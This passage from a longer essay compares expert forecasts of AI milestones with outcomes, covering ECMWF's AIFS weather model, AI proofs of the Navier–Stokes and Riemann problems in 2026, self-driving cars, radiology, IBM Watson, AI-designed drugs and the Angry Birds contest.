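*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that ECMWF had been running its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), four times a day since October 2023, less than a year after GraphCast appeared. AIFS entered regular service alongside the physics model on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS was up to 20% better than the physics model on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Both models start from the same estimate of the current atmosphere, but AIFS has a coarser grid, at 28 kilometres against 9.

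The first version also had faults, and in August 2025 ECMWF released an update to correct its rain forecasts. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, note that the first generation of AI models tended to produce overly smooth forecasts, the problem Lam and colleagues had tested for. On 1 July 2025, ECMWF put into service a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts at a time. ECMWF says a second version of AIFS is better than the physics model at forecasting waves several days ahead.

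### What each side supplied

Google was the incumbent in translation but an entrant in weather forecasting. In translation, universities supplied the public tests and many of the ideas, while Google supplied the private data, the chips and a service that could use the result. In weather, the entrants supplied machine learning skill and a moderate amount of compute, while the incumbent supplied the training examples, the starting point for every forecast and the model to beat.

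Anyone who looked only for a richer newcomer would have missed the change in weather forecasting. ECMWF could have afforded to train FourCastNet many times over, so the waiting-time formula would have predicted no saving. The entrants were ahead in a method the field had only begun to try. The useful signs in 2021 were the free data set, the clear scores and the first academic results, much as in protein structure prediction before 2018.

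Incumbents mattered more for the deployment milestones. Google could put neural translation into a service that people already used, and ECMWF already supplied forecasts to national weather services. Neither had to find customers for a new product, which helps explain why regular use followed good test results within a few years.

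## Forecasts recorded in advance: mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Mathematicians left a better record of their expectations than Go programmers and structural biologists, whose expectations survive mostly in interviews, essays and recollections. In the two years before AI solved a Millennium problem, several mathematicians said publicly what they thought it could do soon, one bet money on it, and an expert panel gave probabilities for almost exactly what then happened. By 2025 AI companies were also working openly on mathematics, so nobody could later say that a rich newcomer had arrived without warning.

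| When | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Terence Tao, mathematician | FrontierMath problems will resist AI for several years at least | AI solved nearly all of a harder set by September 2026 |
| January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | a Millennium problem within about a year and a half | OpenAI solved one 20 months later |
| March 2025 | Daniel Litt, mathematician | under 25% that AI matches the year's best papers by 2030 | undecided, but Litt expects to lose |
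| June 2025 | president of the Clay Mathematics Institute | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about the Millennium problems | OpenAI solved one 15 months later |
| July 2025 | Litt | no AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly on the horizon | proof 16 months later |
| August–September 2025 | expert panel, median | a Millennium problem: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | OpenAI solved one a year later |
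| 2026 | Tao | Riemann hypothesis with AI's help, perhaps in 2050 | proof in November 2026 |

### What mathematicians said

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. When it launched in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of them. Tao, a Fields Medalist, had seen some of the harder problems when he made his forecast. Epoch AI later added a harder set, Tier 4, on which the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. In the 2025 panel, 23% of the experts had expected FrontierMath to reach that point by the end of 2030.

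Trend extrapolation did better. In an interview with Litt, an Epoch AI researcher extrapolated from past FrontierMath scores and correctly expected the benchmark to saturate by the end of the following year.

Litt teaches at the University of Toronto and has tested AI models for years. He bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI tools would not be able to write, on their own, papers that Litt judged as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. The cost condition makes this one of the few insider forecasts that state a resource assumption. Litt gave 3:1 odds, so he stood to lose three dollars for every dollar he could win, which makes sense only if he put his chance of losing below 25%. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote in February 2026 that he now expected to lose. His estimate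 of his chance of losing had at least doubled in eleven months, though AI had not yet solved a Millennium problem. He thought his earlier comments had been wrong more in mood than in content, but admitted that he had misjudged even the models that already existed.

Litt made his remark on the Riemann hypothesis between the bet and the admission, just after AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which forecasters in 2022 had thought unlikely. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Litt asking whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was now "clearly on the horizon" and answering "Obviously not." Litt noted that olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, but added that some or all might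 be solved soon. The remark is hard to score as a mistake because he denied only that a proof was clearly in sight, though few readers would have taken it to allow for a proof within 16 months.

The statements by Hassabis and the Clay president appear in *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of Murphy and colleagues. The Clay Mathematics Institute set the seven Millennium problems and awards the prizes, so its president was as well placed as anyone to judge their difficulty, but he gave no date. Hassabis said DeepMind was working with mathematicians and was "close to solving" one of the problems, which the press later identified as Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and only about two months too early, but a different company solved it. He also had an interest in sounding optimistic, and one good forecast does not show that executives forecast well.

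### What the expert panel's numbers meant

LEAP asked its question between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Its 277 experts were computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. Mathematicians were not one of the groups, though at least one took part, so the panel is weak evidence about insiders. Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

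The median answers are close to what history alone would suggest. In the 25 years after the institute set the seven problems, mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert gave 10%, 20% and 60%. Whether or not the panellists did this calculation, their median answers through 2030 left almost no room for AI to speed up progress.

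The wording of the question complicates this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains that a problem counted as solved only once the Clay institute said so. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. This took more than seven years for the Poincaré conjecture. To count by the end of 2027, a solution had to appear by the end of 2025. The forecasts therefore depended on both when a proof would appear and how long the institute would take to recognize it. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 because of the rule, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

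Panellists who gave low figures often cited the rule, so those figures are partly forecasts about procedure. But anyone who applied it strictly would have answered close to zero for 2027, and at least half of the experts answered 10% or more. For 2030, a solution published by the end of 2028 could still count under the rule. If the median expert meant a 20% chance of such a solution, spread evenly over time, the chance of one within the first year was about 7%, compared with about 4% if the expert ignored the rule. The rule hardly affects the 2040 forecast, which implied a 40% chance that AI would make no substantial contribution to any solution in 15 years.

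Formally, the question is still open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute considers a computer check alone insufficient under its rules, because mathematicians must also understand the proof. The 2030 forecasts could still fail on procedural grounds, even though AI has done the mathematics.

### The Navier–Stokes result

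The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Real fluids cannot do this, so a breakdown would show where the equations stop describing them. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid initially at rest can reach such a breakdown under a smooth outside force. It also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

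The main idea came earlier, from Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In his 2021 doctoral thesis and later work with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, he found a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution of the equations, but together they add up to a solution that breaks down. By 2023 the pair had made this work for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The remaining difficulty was that the prize problem requires a smooth force. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces for all the layers added up to a rough one. Most researchers were using computer simulations instead, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, so a specialist who judged progress by the field's main approach could easily have missed how close this approach was to a solution.

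OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system found the rest. The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, it set the model to work on all the open ones. Many copies of the model worked as agents that could run code, read a saved version of the internet and message each other. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down.

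About 100 agents first settled the same question for the Euler equations without an outside force, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. It used its coding system, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write and check the Lean version.

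The 10,000 agents worked for at most 880,000 hours in total over the 88 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The true figure is lower because some joined later. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, used the public price of GPT-6 Astra to estimate that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) the agents wrote on all the problems cost $15 million. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

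That is too much to meet the cost condition in Litt's bet on any ordinary reading, but the cost may fall. If it fell 13-fold a year, the average rate Roodman and Bye found for test scores, the same work would cost $500,000 after one year and about $38,000 after two. However, their figures come from short questions and may not hold for a search by thousands of agents.

### Who deserves the credit, and what the money bought

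The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had worked on related equations for most of a year with the help of Claude and Codex, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing of their work, and that it did not answer when he asked whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions.

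OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and that the pair reached their Euler result first. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the two proofs differ significantly. It thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck denied using the pair's prompts or proofs, while the magazine noted that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes resembled theirs.

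Both teams built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The institute's rules, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, allow it to include the author of earlier work in an award if a solution depends crucially on that work.

The rivalry also gives a rough idea of how much time OpenAI's millions saved. Williams reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution of their own on 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement. By then they could read OpenAI's proof, and Alpöge worked for a company with a great deal of compute, so they might otherwise have needed longer. Even if OpenAI's run brought the result forward by a year, that would explain only a small part of the error of someone who expected it in the late 2030s. Most of the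 error came from misjudging how good the models would be by 2026. Companies had spent billions on the research and training behind that improvement, and a forecaster looking only at the budget for one problem would not have counted that money.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If this conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, is true, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as mathematicians could hope. In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed but improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

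By October, AI had proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function lies more than 3/8 from the critical line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports this in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) and says that it already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of a full proof moved only from the 2040s in July to about 2035 just before the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz notes that many users rarely update their forecasts, so they probably expected a somewhat earlier date.

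Tao's guess of 2050, which Williams reports, is the largest miss by an insider in this case, though he was speculating and attached no probability to it. Superforecasters made a much smaller error, giving a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Aaronson was more cautious. When someone asked him at a dinner the evening before the announcement whether a proof was still several years away, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. One reader of his blog had bet a penny that the hypothesis would be settled by the end of 2027.

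On 20 November Alpöge released a proof written entirely in Lean, about 17 million lines long. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community checked it with several programs and declared "full confidence" in it. The work took about six weeks. Alpöge's timeline begins with an argument OpenAI published on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

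Alpöge is a number theorist who had planned since his student days to work on the problem, but only "in decades". In the note announcing the proof, he writes that he chose the direction by combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting for the full problem. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" him, using parts of mathematics in which he had little expertise. The proof therefore came from a specialist in the field who worked for Anthropic, much as Aja Huang and David Silver had brought their knowledge of computer Go to DeepMind. He has not said how much compute he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, so nobody outside Anthropic can compare the proof's cost with that of the Navier–Stokes proof.

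A mathematician working without AI may also have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof of more than 900 pages with colleagues months earlier, and other mathematicians are still checking it. He says it has problems and is far from ready. If it can be repaired, forecasts of 2035 or 2050 would have been too late even without AI.

### Which reasons for a late date failed

Many LEAP panellists who gave low probabilities argued that a Millennium problem needs "deep conceptual breakthroughs" and that AI could only apply known techniques. They were largely right that Navier–Stokes needed a new idea, but Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba had published one before the survey. The remaining work was technically hard, and AI proved very good at it. A forecaster who says that a problem needs new ideas should therefore check whether someone has recently supplied them.

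The Riemann proof is stronger evidence against the argument. In March 2026 Tao said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics, or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked before. Alpöge's account fits the second possibility. He describes an argument that builds on an older proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis, but imitates one of its steps with tools from a different branch of number theory. He says Claude suggested one of the steps that amazed him most. Tao may well have described the difficulty correctly, but a human working with AI overcame it within eight months. AlQuraishi made the same mistake about proteins, because he knew what his field lacked but not how quickly a newcomer could supply it.

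Historical base rates failed more clearly. The rate of one solution in 25 years came from mathematicians working without capable AI, so it could predict the next few years only if AI changed little. Mayland handled the rate better. He counted from when mathematicians first posed the problems, about a century ago on average, which makes progress look even slower. But he gave Hassabis's statement the most weight, and he guessed that he was more likely to be underestimating AI than overestimating it.

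Several panellists thought that such work was beyond the current type of model and would take "entirely new architectures". Claude is a large language model, so the Riemann proof counts directly against this view. Another panellist doubted that training could take models beyond the level of human experts, because it needs problems with an automatic way to reward success. Optimistic panellists had answered this in part by pointing out that mathematics can be checked. A Lean proof either passes or fails, so a system can try many approaches and reliably recognise a correct one. Spending money was effective in Go because results could be checked quickly and with little computation, and the same is true of mathematics, at least for problems that people can state precisely in Lean.

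### Whether anyone had allowed for thousands of agents

LEAP's summary of panellists' reasons lists better models, links to proof-checking software and collaboration with mathematicians, but does not mention anyone asking what would happen if a company spent millions of dollars on a single problem for a few days. Mayland came close when he warned himself that problems which seem extremely hard to people might be relatively easy for a system that could draw on "massive amounts of computational ability". He gave twice the median expert's probability for 2030.

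Litt had thought about scale in more detail, and told Epoch AI that existing models could probably settle some mildly interesting conjectures if they had about a million attempts. He also noted that number theorists had long predicted, with reasonable accuracy, when faster computers would make certain calculations possible. But he saw large-scale search mostly as a way to look for interesting examples, and expected more running time to produce more attempts without better ideas. He thought the main obstacle to high-quality research was that models could not do anything that takes a person six months.

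OpenAI's system got round that obstacle by dividing the work among agents, which sent each other 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. OpenAI repeatedly gathered what the groups had learned and gave it to them as a new starting point. Later attempts could then build on earlier ones, which a million separate attempts cannot do. It is unclear how much this contributed, because the model was also far stronger than its predecessors. OpenAI has not reported how the same 10,000 agents would have performed with an older model, or how the new model would have performed alone.

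A forecaster in 2025 would also have had to guess that someone would pay for the attempt. OpenAI decided to try within days because of a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company wanted to find out whether its own model could match that. The prize money was not the motive, since OpenAI has said it will not collect it. Nobody could have predicted the rumour, but the companies' rivalry was easier to foresee, and it made a costly attempt on a famous problem much more likely than the prize money did.

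## Cases where the entrants were late or nobody entered

Go, protein structure and the Riemann hypothesis became well known partly because AI got there sooner than specialists expected. Such cases can't show a bias by themselves, even if every story is accurate. Suppose specialists had dated 40 milestones and well-funded entrants then took up half of them, with these invented results:

| | Specialists' date too late | Date about right or too early |
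|---|---|---|
| Well-funded entrant | 8 | 12 |
| No such entrant | 8 | 12 |

In the full table, the specialists' dates were too late 40% of the time whether or not an entrant came, so the money made no difference. Newspapers write about the eight cases at the top left, where an entrant came and the date was too late, and the other cases get less attention. Someone who hears only of those eight will conclude that specialists always underestimate what money can do. The other cells are needed to tell whether there is a bias: if only two of the twenty dates in the bottom row had been too late, the same eight cases would be part of good evidence for one.

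### Self-driving cars

Between 2015 and 2019 several companies gave dates for cars that would drive themselves.

| When | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project | his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years | the project, renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020 |
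| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla | full autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small taxi service in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| August 2016 | Ford | taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Ford's partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| November 2017 | General Motors | driverless rides in big cities in 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise opened a service in San Francisco in 2022 |
| April 2019 | Musk | over a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

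The companies had plenty of money. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that the whole industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022, more than 10,000 times the few million dollars that the computing for AlphaFold 2 probably cost.

AI researchers were more cautious than the companies. In a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they gave a 50% chance that AI would drive a truck better than people by 2027. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was more sceptical still. In January 2018 he published predictions with dates running to 2050, and he has graded them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*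 (Brooks, 2022), he explains that he made them because he saw "an immense amount of hype" and a public already worried about truck drivers' jobs.

His record is mixed. He expected driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028, which still looks safe. He also expected that before 2032 no service in a major city would carry people between any two points they chose, even within a limited area. Waymo already does this in San Francisco, so most people would say that forecast was too late. However, remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, and Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, names the rate of human intervention as the key measure. He thinks Waymo and Amazon's Zoox alone will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States or are abandoned.

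The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) said events had vindicated the sceptics when the authorities ordered robotaxis off San Francisco's streets. The order applied to Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, while Waymo kept its permit and expanded. The column also quotes Brooks warning that "there may be yet another AI winter" soon, meaning a collapse in funding and interest. None came in the next two years. Brooks judged the companies' promises about cars well, but he was a poor guide to AI in general, which is outside his field of robotics.

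#### Two forecasts for 2027

The LEAP panel's experts forecast what share of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 would be in cars that need no human driver within a set area and set conditions. Their median forecast was 7.3%. In the last quarter of 2024 the share was 0.27%, all of it Waymo's. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whose views on the Millennium problems came up earlier, told FRI that he forecast 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030.

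Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which would take it from 0.27% to 2.2% in three years and 17.3% in six. The experts' median matches tripling every year, though they may not have worked it out that way, so the disagreement is about the rate of growth. Mayland thought the experts were assuming that fast progress in AI meant fast progress on the roads. He compared AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because a company must expand city by city, with new rules in each. A serious accident could also stop growth for a year, which would halve his 2030 figure.

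So far the experts are ahead. Waymo gave about 14 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. It would have to keep growing at that rate for two more years for the 7.3% forecast to be right. The panel had no group of roboticists, so the result will be little evidence about them.

#### Proving that a car is safe

AlphaGo reached its milestone despite losing a game to Lee Sedol, but Cruise lost its permit after one accident. Self-driving cars are judged by how rarely they have the worst accidents, and measuring that takes a long time.

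In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how long it would take to show, by test driving, that self-driving cars are no more deadly than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would still drive 275 million miles without a death about 5% of the time. To be 95% sure its cars are no more deadly, a company therefore needs 275 million miles with no deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

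A company can finish sooner by buying more cars, since a thousand would need only fifteen months. Strictly speaking, though, a large change to the software restarts the count of miles, while a Go programmer can test a new version overnight. Companies can learn sooner from minor crashes, which are far more common. Even so, by September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven only about 127 million miles without anyone at the wheel.

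Regulation explains less of the delay than people often think. Arizona had few rules and welcomed the companies, yet Waymo did not open driverless rides to the public there until late 2020. General Motors and Musk had expected large-scale services by then.

### Radiology

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton was an outsider to radiology, and his forecast was much too early.

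American hospitals did not follow the advice to stop training radiologists. In 2025 their training programmes offered about 1,200 places in diagnostic radiology, a record. The Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Radiologists need at least five years of training after medical school, so hospitals that had stopped training them in 2016 would have run short from about 2021, when AI had still not replaced radiologists.

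By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology, and 48% of radiologists in a 2024 European survey said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018. But most tools look for only one or a few conditions, whereas a radiologist must notice anything that is wrong. Radiologists also spend only about a third of their working time reading images, according to one American study, and the rest on tasks such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching.

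Hinton's claim about what AI would be able to do has held up better than his advice, which made sense only if deployment followed at once. In a Swedish trial that began in 2021, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual reading by two radiologists and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. The first analysis, which covered 80,000 women, came out in 2023, so checking one use of AI for one disease took more than two years. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He still thought he had been right about the direction and wrong about the timing.

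### IBM's Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon applied it to medicine. From 2012, doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, helped train Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for individual patients. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, worked with IBM on a separate advisory program. By the time MD Anderson shelved the project in 2016, it had spent $62 million, according to auditors at the University of Texas, and doctors had never used the program to treat patients.

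Watson for Oncology reached hospitals, mainly in Asia. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published extracts from internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. The program had learned largely from patient cases that a few specialists had invented, rather than from real patients' records. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying companies with health data. In 2022 it sold most of the business, reportedly for little more than $1 billion.

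IBM gave no specific date that could be scored as a forecast, but it marketed the product as ready years before it was. Cancer specialists were not the sceptics in this case, since two of the world's best-known cancer hospitals were IBM's partners. The specialists knew the medicine but were no better than IBM at judging what the software could learn.

Watson lacked most of what helped AlphaFold. There was no large public archive of patients' treatments and results. Learning whether a recommendation was right may take years, and a patient's outcome depends on much besides the treatment. Hospitals usually measured how often Watson agreed with their own doctors. More engineers could not have fixed this poor measure, which would give full marks to a program that copied every local habit and lower the score of one that found a better treatment.

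### Drugs designed with AI

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner began testing what they called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They dropped it after the first phase, which mainly tests safety. Several other companies' drugs did well in the first phase and then disappointed in the second, which tests whether a drug works. Demis Hassabis, who runs the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, but Isomorphic had none in trials by then.

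The furthest advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring from Insilico Medicine, which used AI to find both the target in the body and the molecule. Insilico started work in 2019 and had its molecule by early 2021. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, treated its first patient on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well. The whole process would then take about eleven years, including less than two to design the drug. If a computer had designed the molecule overnight, the drug would reach patients in 2028 instead of 2030.

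Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The word "generative" matters because in 2023 the Japanese company Takeda began Phase 3 trials of a psoriasis drug whose makers had used physics simulations and machine learning to choose the molecule. Whether AI "discovered" that drug depends on the definition, which the LEAP panel also struggled with. Some panellists counted any use of machine learning, and others asked whether simple statistical methods should count.

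That panel forecast what share of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. The median expert said 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Panellists with low forecasts pointed out that trials and approval usually take more than ten years, and that early AI drugs "sped through Phase I" before slowing to the usual rate in Phase II. Those arguments are nearly decisive for 2027, because rentosertib cannot be on sale by then and any sales must come from drugs that count as AI-discovered only under a loose definition. By 2040 there is time for several rounds of trials, and superforecasters gave 45% for that year, compared with the experts' 25%. Superforecasters, or at least Mayland, were more cautious than the experts about cars in 2027, so neither group is always more optimistic.

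### Angry Birds

In the video game Angry Birds, the player fires birds from a catapult at towers of blocks to destroy the pigs inside. Since the early 2010s, researchers have run AIBirds, an annual contest for programs that play previously unseen levels. The long-term goal is to build a program that beats the best human players.

In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected this milestone sooner than any of the other 31. The median forecast was three years, from 39 answers. Researchers gave it the earliest date again in 2019 and 2022.

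| Asked in | Who | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | 2019 or 2020, depending on how the answers are combined |
| 2019 | AI researchers | late 2022 |
| 2022 | AI researchers | 2024 |
| October 2025 | users of the forecasting site Metaculus | January 2026 |

The first three dates passed without a winner. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the researchers in 2019 had put a 75% chance on a win by early 2024. The 70 people who answered Metaculus' *Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?* (2016) gave AI a 60% chance. Humans won that year, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*, which is about one of the university's own computer scientists. The forecast therefore had a Brier score of 0.36, worse than an answer of 50% would have scored. Two years later the contest's organisers were still hopeful,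 and Renz, Ge and colleagues (2019) asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* whether this could be the year that AI overtook people.

By 2022 the organisers sounded less hopeful. *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post, quotes a statement on their website that no program came close to good human players and none based on deep learning had reached the semi-finals. Most entries looked for the best shot with the current bird. The organisers added "deceptive" levels, where the obvious first shot spoils the later ones, to push programmers to write programs that plan ahead. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes a related test with 75 types of level, scored so that random play gets 0 and an average person gets 100. Programs from the contest scored 14 at most.

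General-purpose AI models did better, though worse than a human player. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) showed 17 models screenshots of 34 levels and asked them to choose the angle and power of each shot. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finished 14 levels, compared with 22 for a human player and 6 for random shots. The models had trouble predicting how the damage from one bird would change the tower for the next. Nobody had trained them for the game, and they are now more than a year and a half old, so the result is a poor guide to what a company could do today.

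#### Too hard, or nobody tried

Two explanations fit this record. *Forecasting AI Progress* suggests that the milestone might be feasible but that no large organisation had put effort into it. Academic groups with little compute had won in most years. The organisers thought the problem was hard because a program receives only the screen image, which deep learning handles poorly.

The 2016 survey question set aside whether any lab would want to try, so nobody can prove that forecast wrong if no lab tries. The 2019 question also covered labs' willingness, and that forecast failed, whether the researchers misjudged the difficulty or only the labs' interest.

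A comparison within the 2016 survey suggests that lack of interest is at least part of the answer. Respondents expected programs to take years longer to beat professional testers at all the old Atari games, with forecasts between 2025 and 2033 depending on the calculation. DeepMind, which had long used Atari games to test its methods, published a system in March 2020 that beat the human benchmark on every game in a standard set of 57. Not everyone counts this as reaching the milestone, because the survey also required that the system have no game-specific knowledge. The AI researchers ranked the two games by difficulty, but programs first mastered the one that had attracted more investment. A forecaster who had asked which companies cared about each game would have done better.

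The survey itself may have slightly increased interest in the contest. *Atari early*, a post on the survey's first results, notes that the contest's website cited the forecast as pressure to do better. This did not bring in a large company.

A lack of rich entrants does not always mean a long wait. In the board game Stratego, players hide the identity of their pieces. DeepMind introduced a strong program in 2022 but did not go on to beat the best player. Researchers at four American universities did so in 2026, when their program won 15 games, drew four and lost one against a four-time world champion, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). They had added a network that guesses the hidden pieces, so the program could search likely positions instead of all possible ones. The program learned from 163 million games against itself, which a university could now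 afford.

### The table with real cases

The cases can now go into the table from the start of the section, except those of Hinton and the car companies, who were not insiders. Some of the insiders gave no date but were clearly not too pessimistic.

| | Insiders too late | Insiders about right or too early |
|---|---|---|
| Well-funded entrant | Go (Coulom); protein structure (AlQuraishi); Riemann hypothesis (Tao); driverless taxis within a limited area (Brooks) | Go (Hsu, Yamashita, Bowling); driverless taxis in most big cities (Brooks); radiologists' jobs; cancer advice (IBM's hospital partners); AI-designed drugs |
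| No such entrant | none | chess in the 1960s (Simon); Angry Birds (AI researchers) |

These cases are not a random sample, so the number in each cell is not a rate. The table does rule out the simplest claim, that specialists' forecasts are always too late when a rich company enters the field. Go and driverless taxis appear on both sides of the top row, and which side a taxi forecast falls on depends on how wide a service it covered.

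The cell is empty partly because people are less likely to notice when a field, by its own efforts, reaches a milestone earlier than its specialists forecast. No newcomer embarrasses the specialists, and few people look up the old forecasts. Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be close to such a case if it can be repaired. While the cell is empty, we can't tell from the cases whether specialists' forecasts are too late because of entrants' money or too late in general.

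A list of milestones fixed before anyone knew the outcomes avoids much of the problem. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander graded all 32 milestones of the 2016 survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He found that the researchers had dated six too early and six too late, and that only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% confidence range. These were AI researchers judging AI, and the even split may not last because many of the milestones had not come due.

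### What made the difference

The successful entrants could check their attempts quickly. The companies working on self-driving cars, cancer advice and drugs had to wait for real-world results, which took millions of miles of driving or years of a patient's illness. The speed of feedback separated the two groups more than the size of their budgets did.

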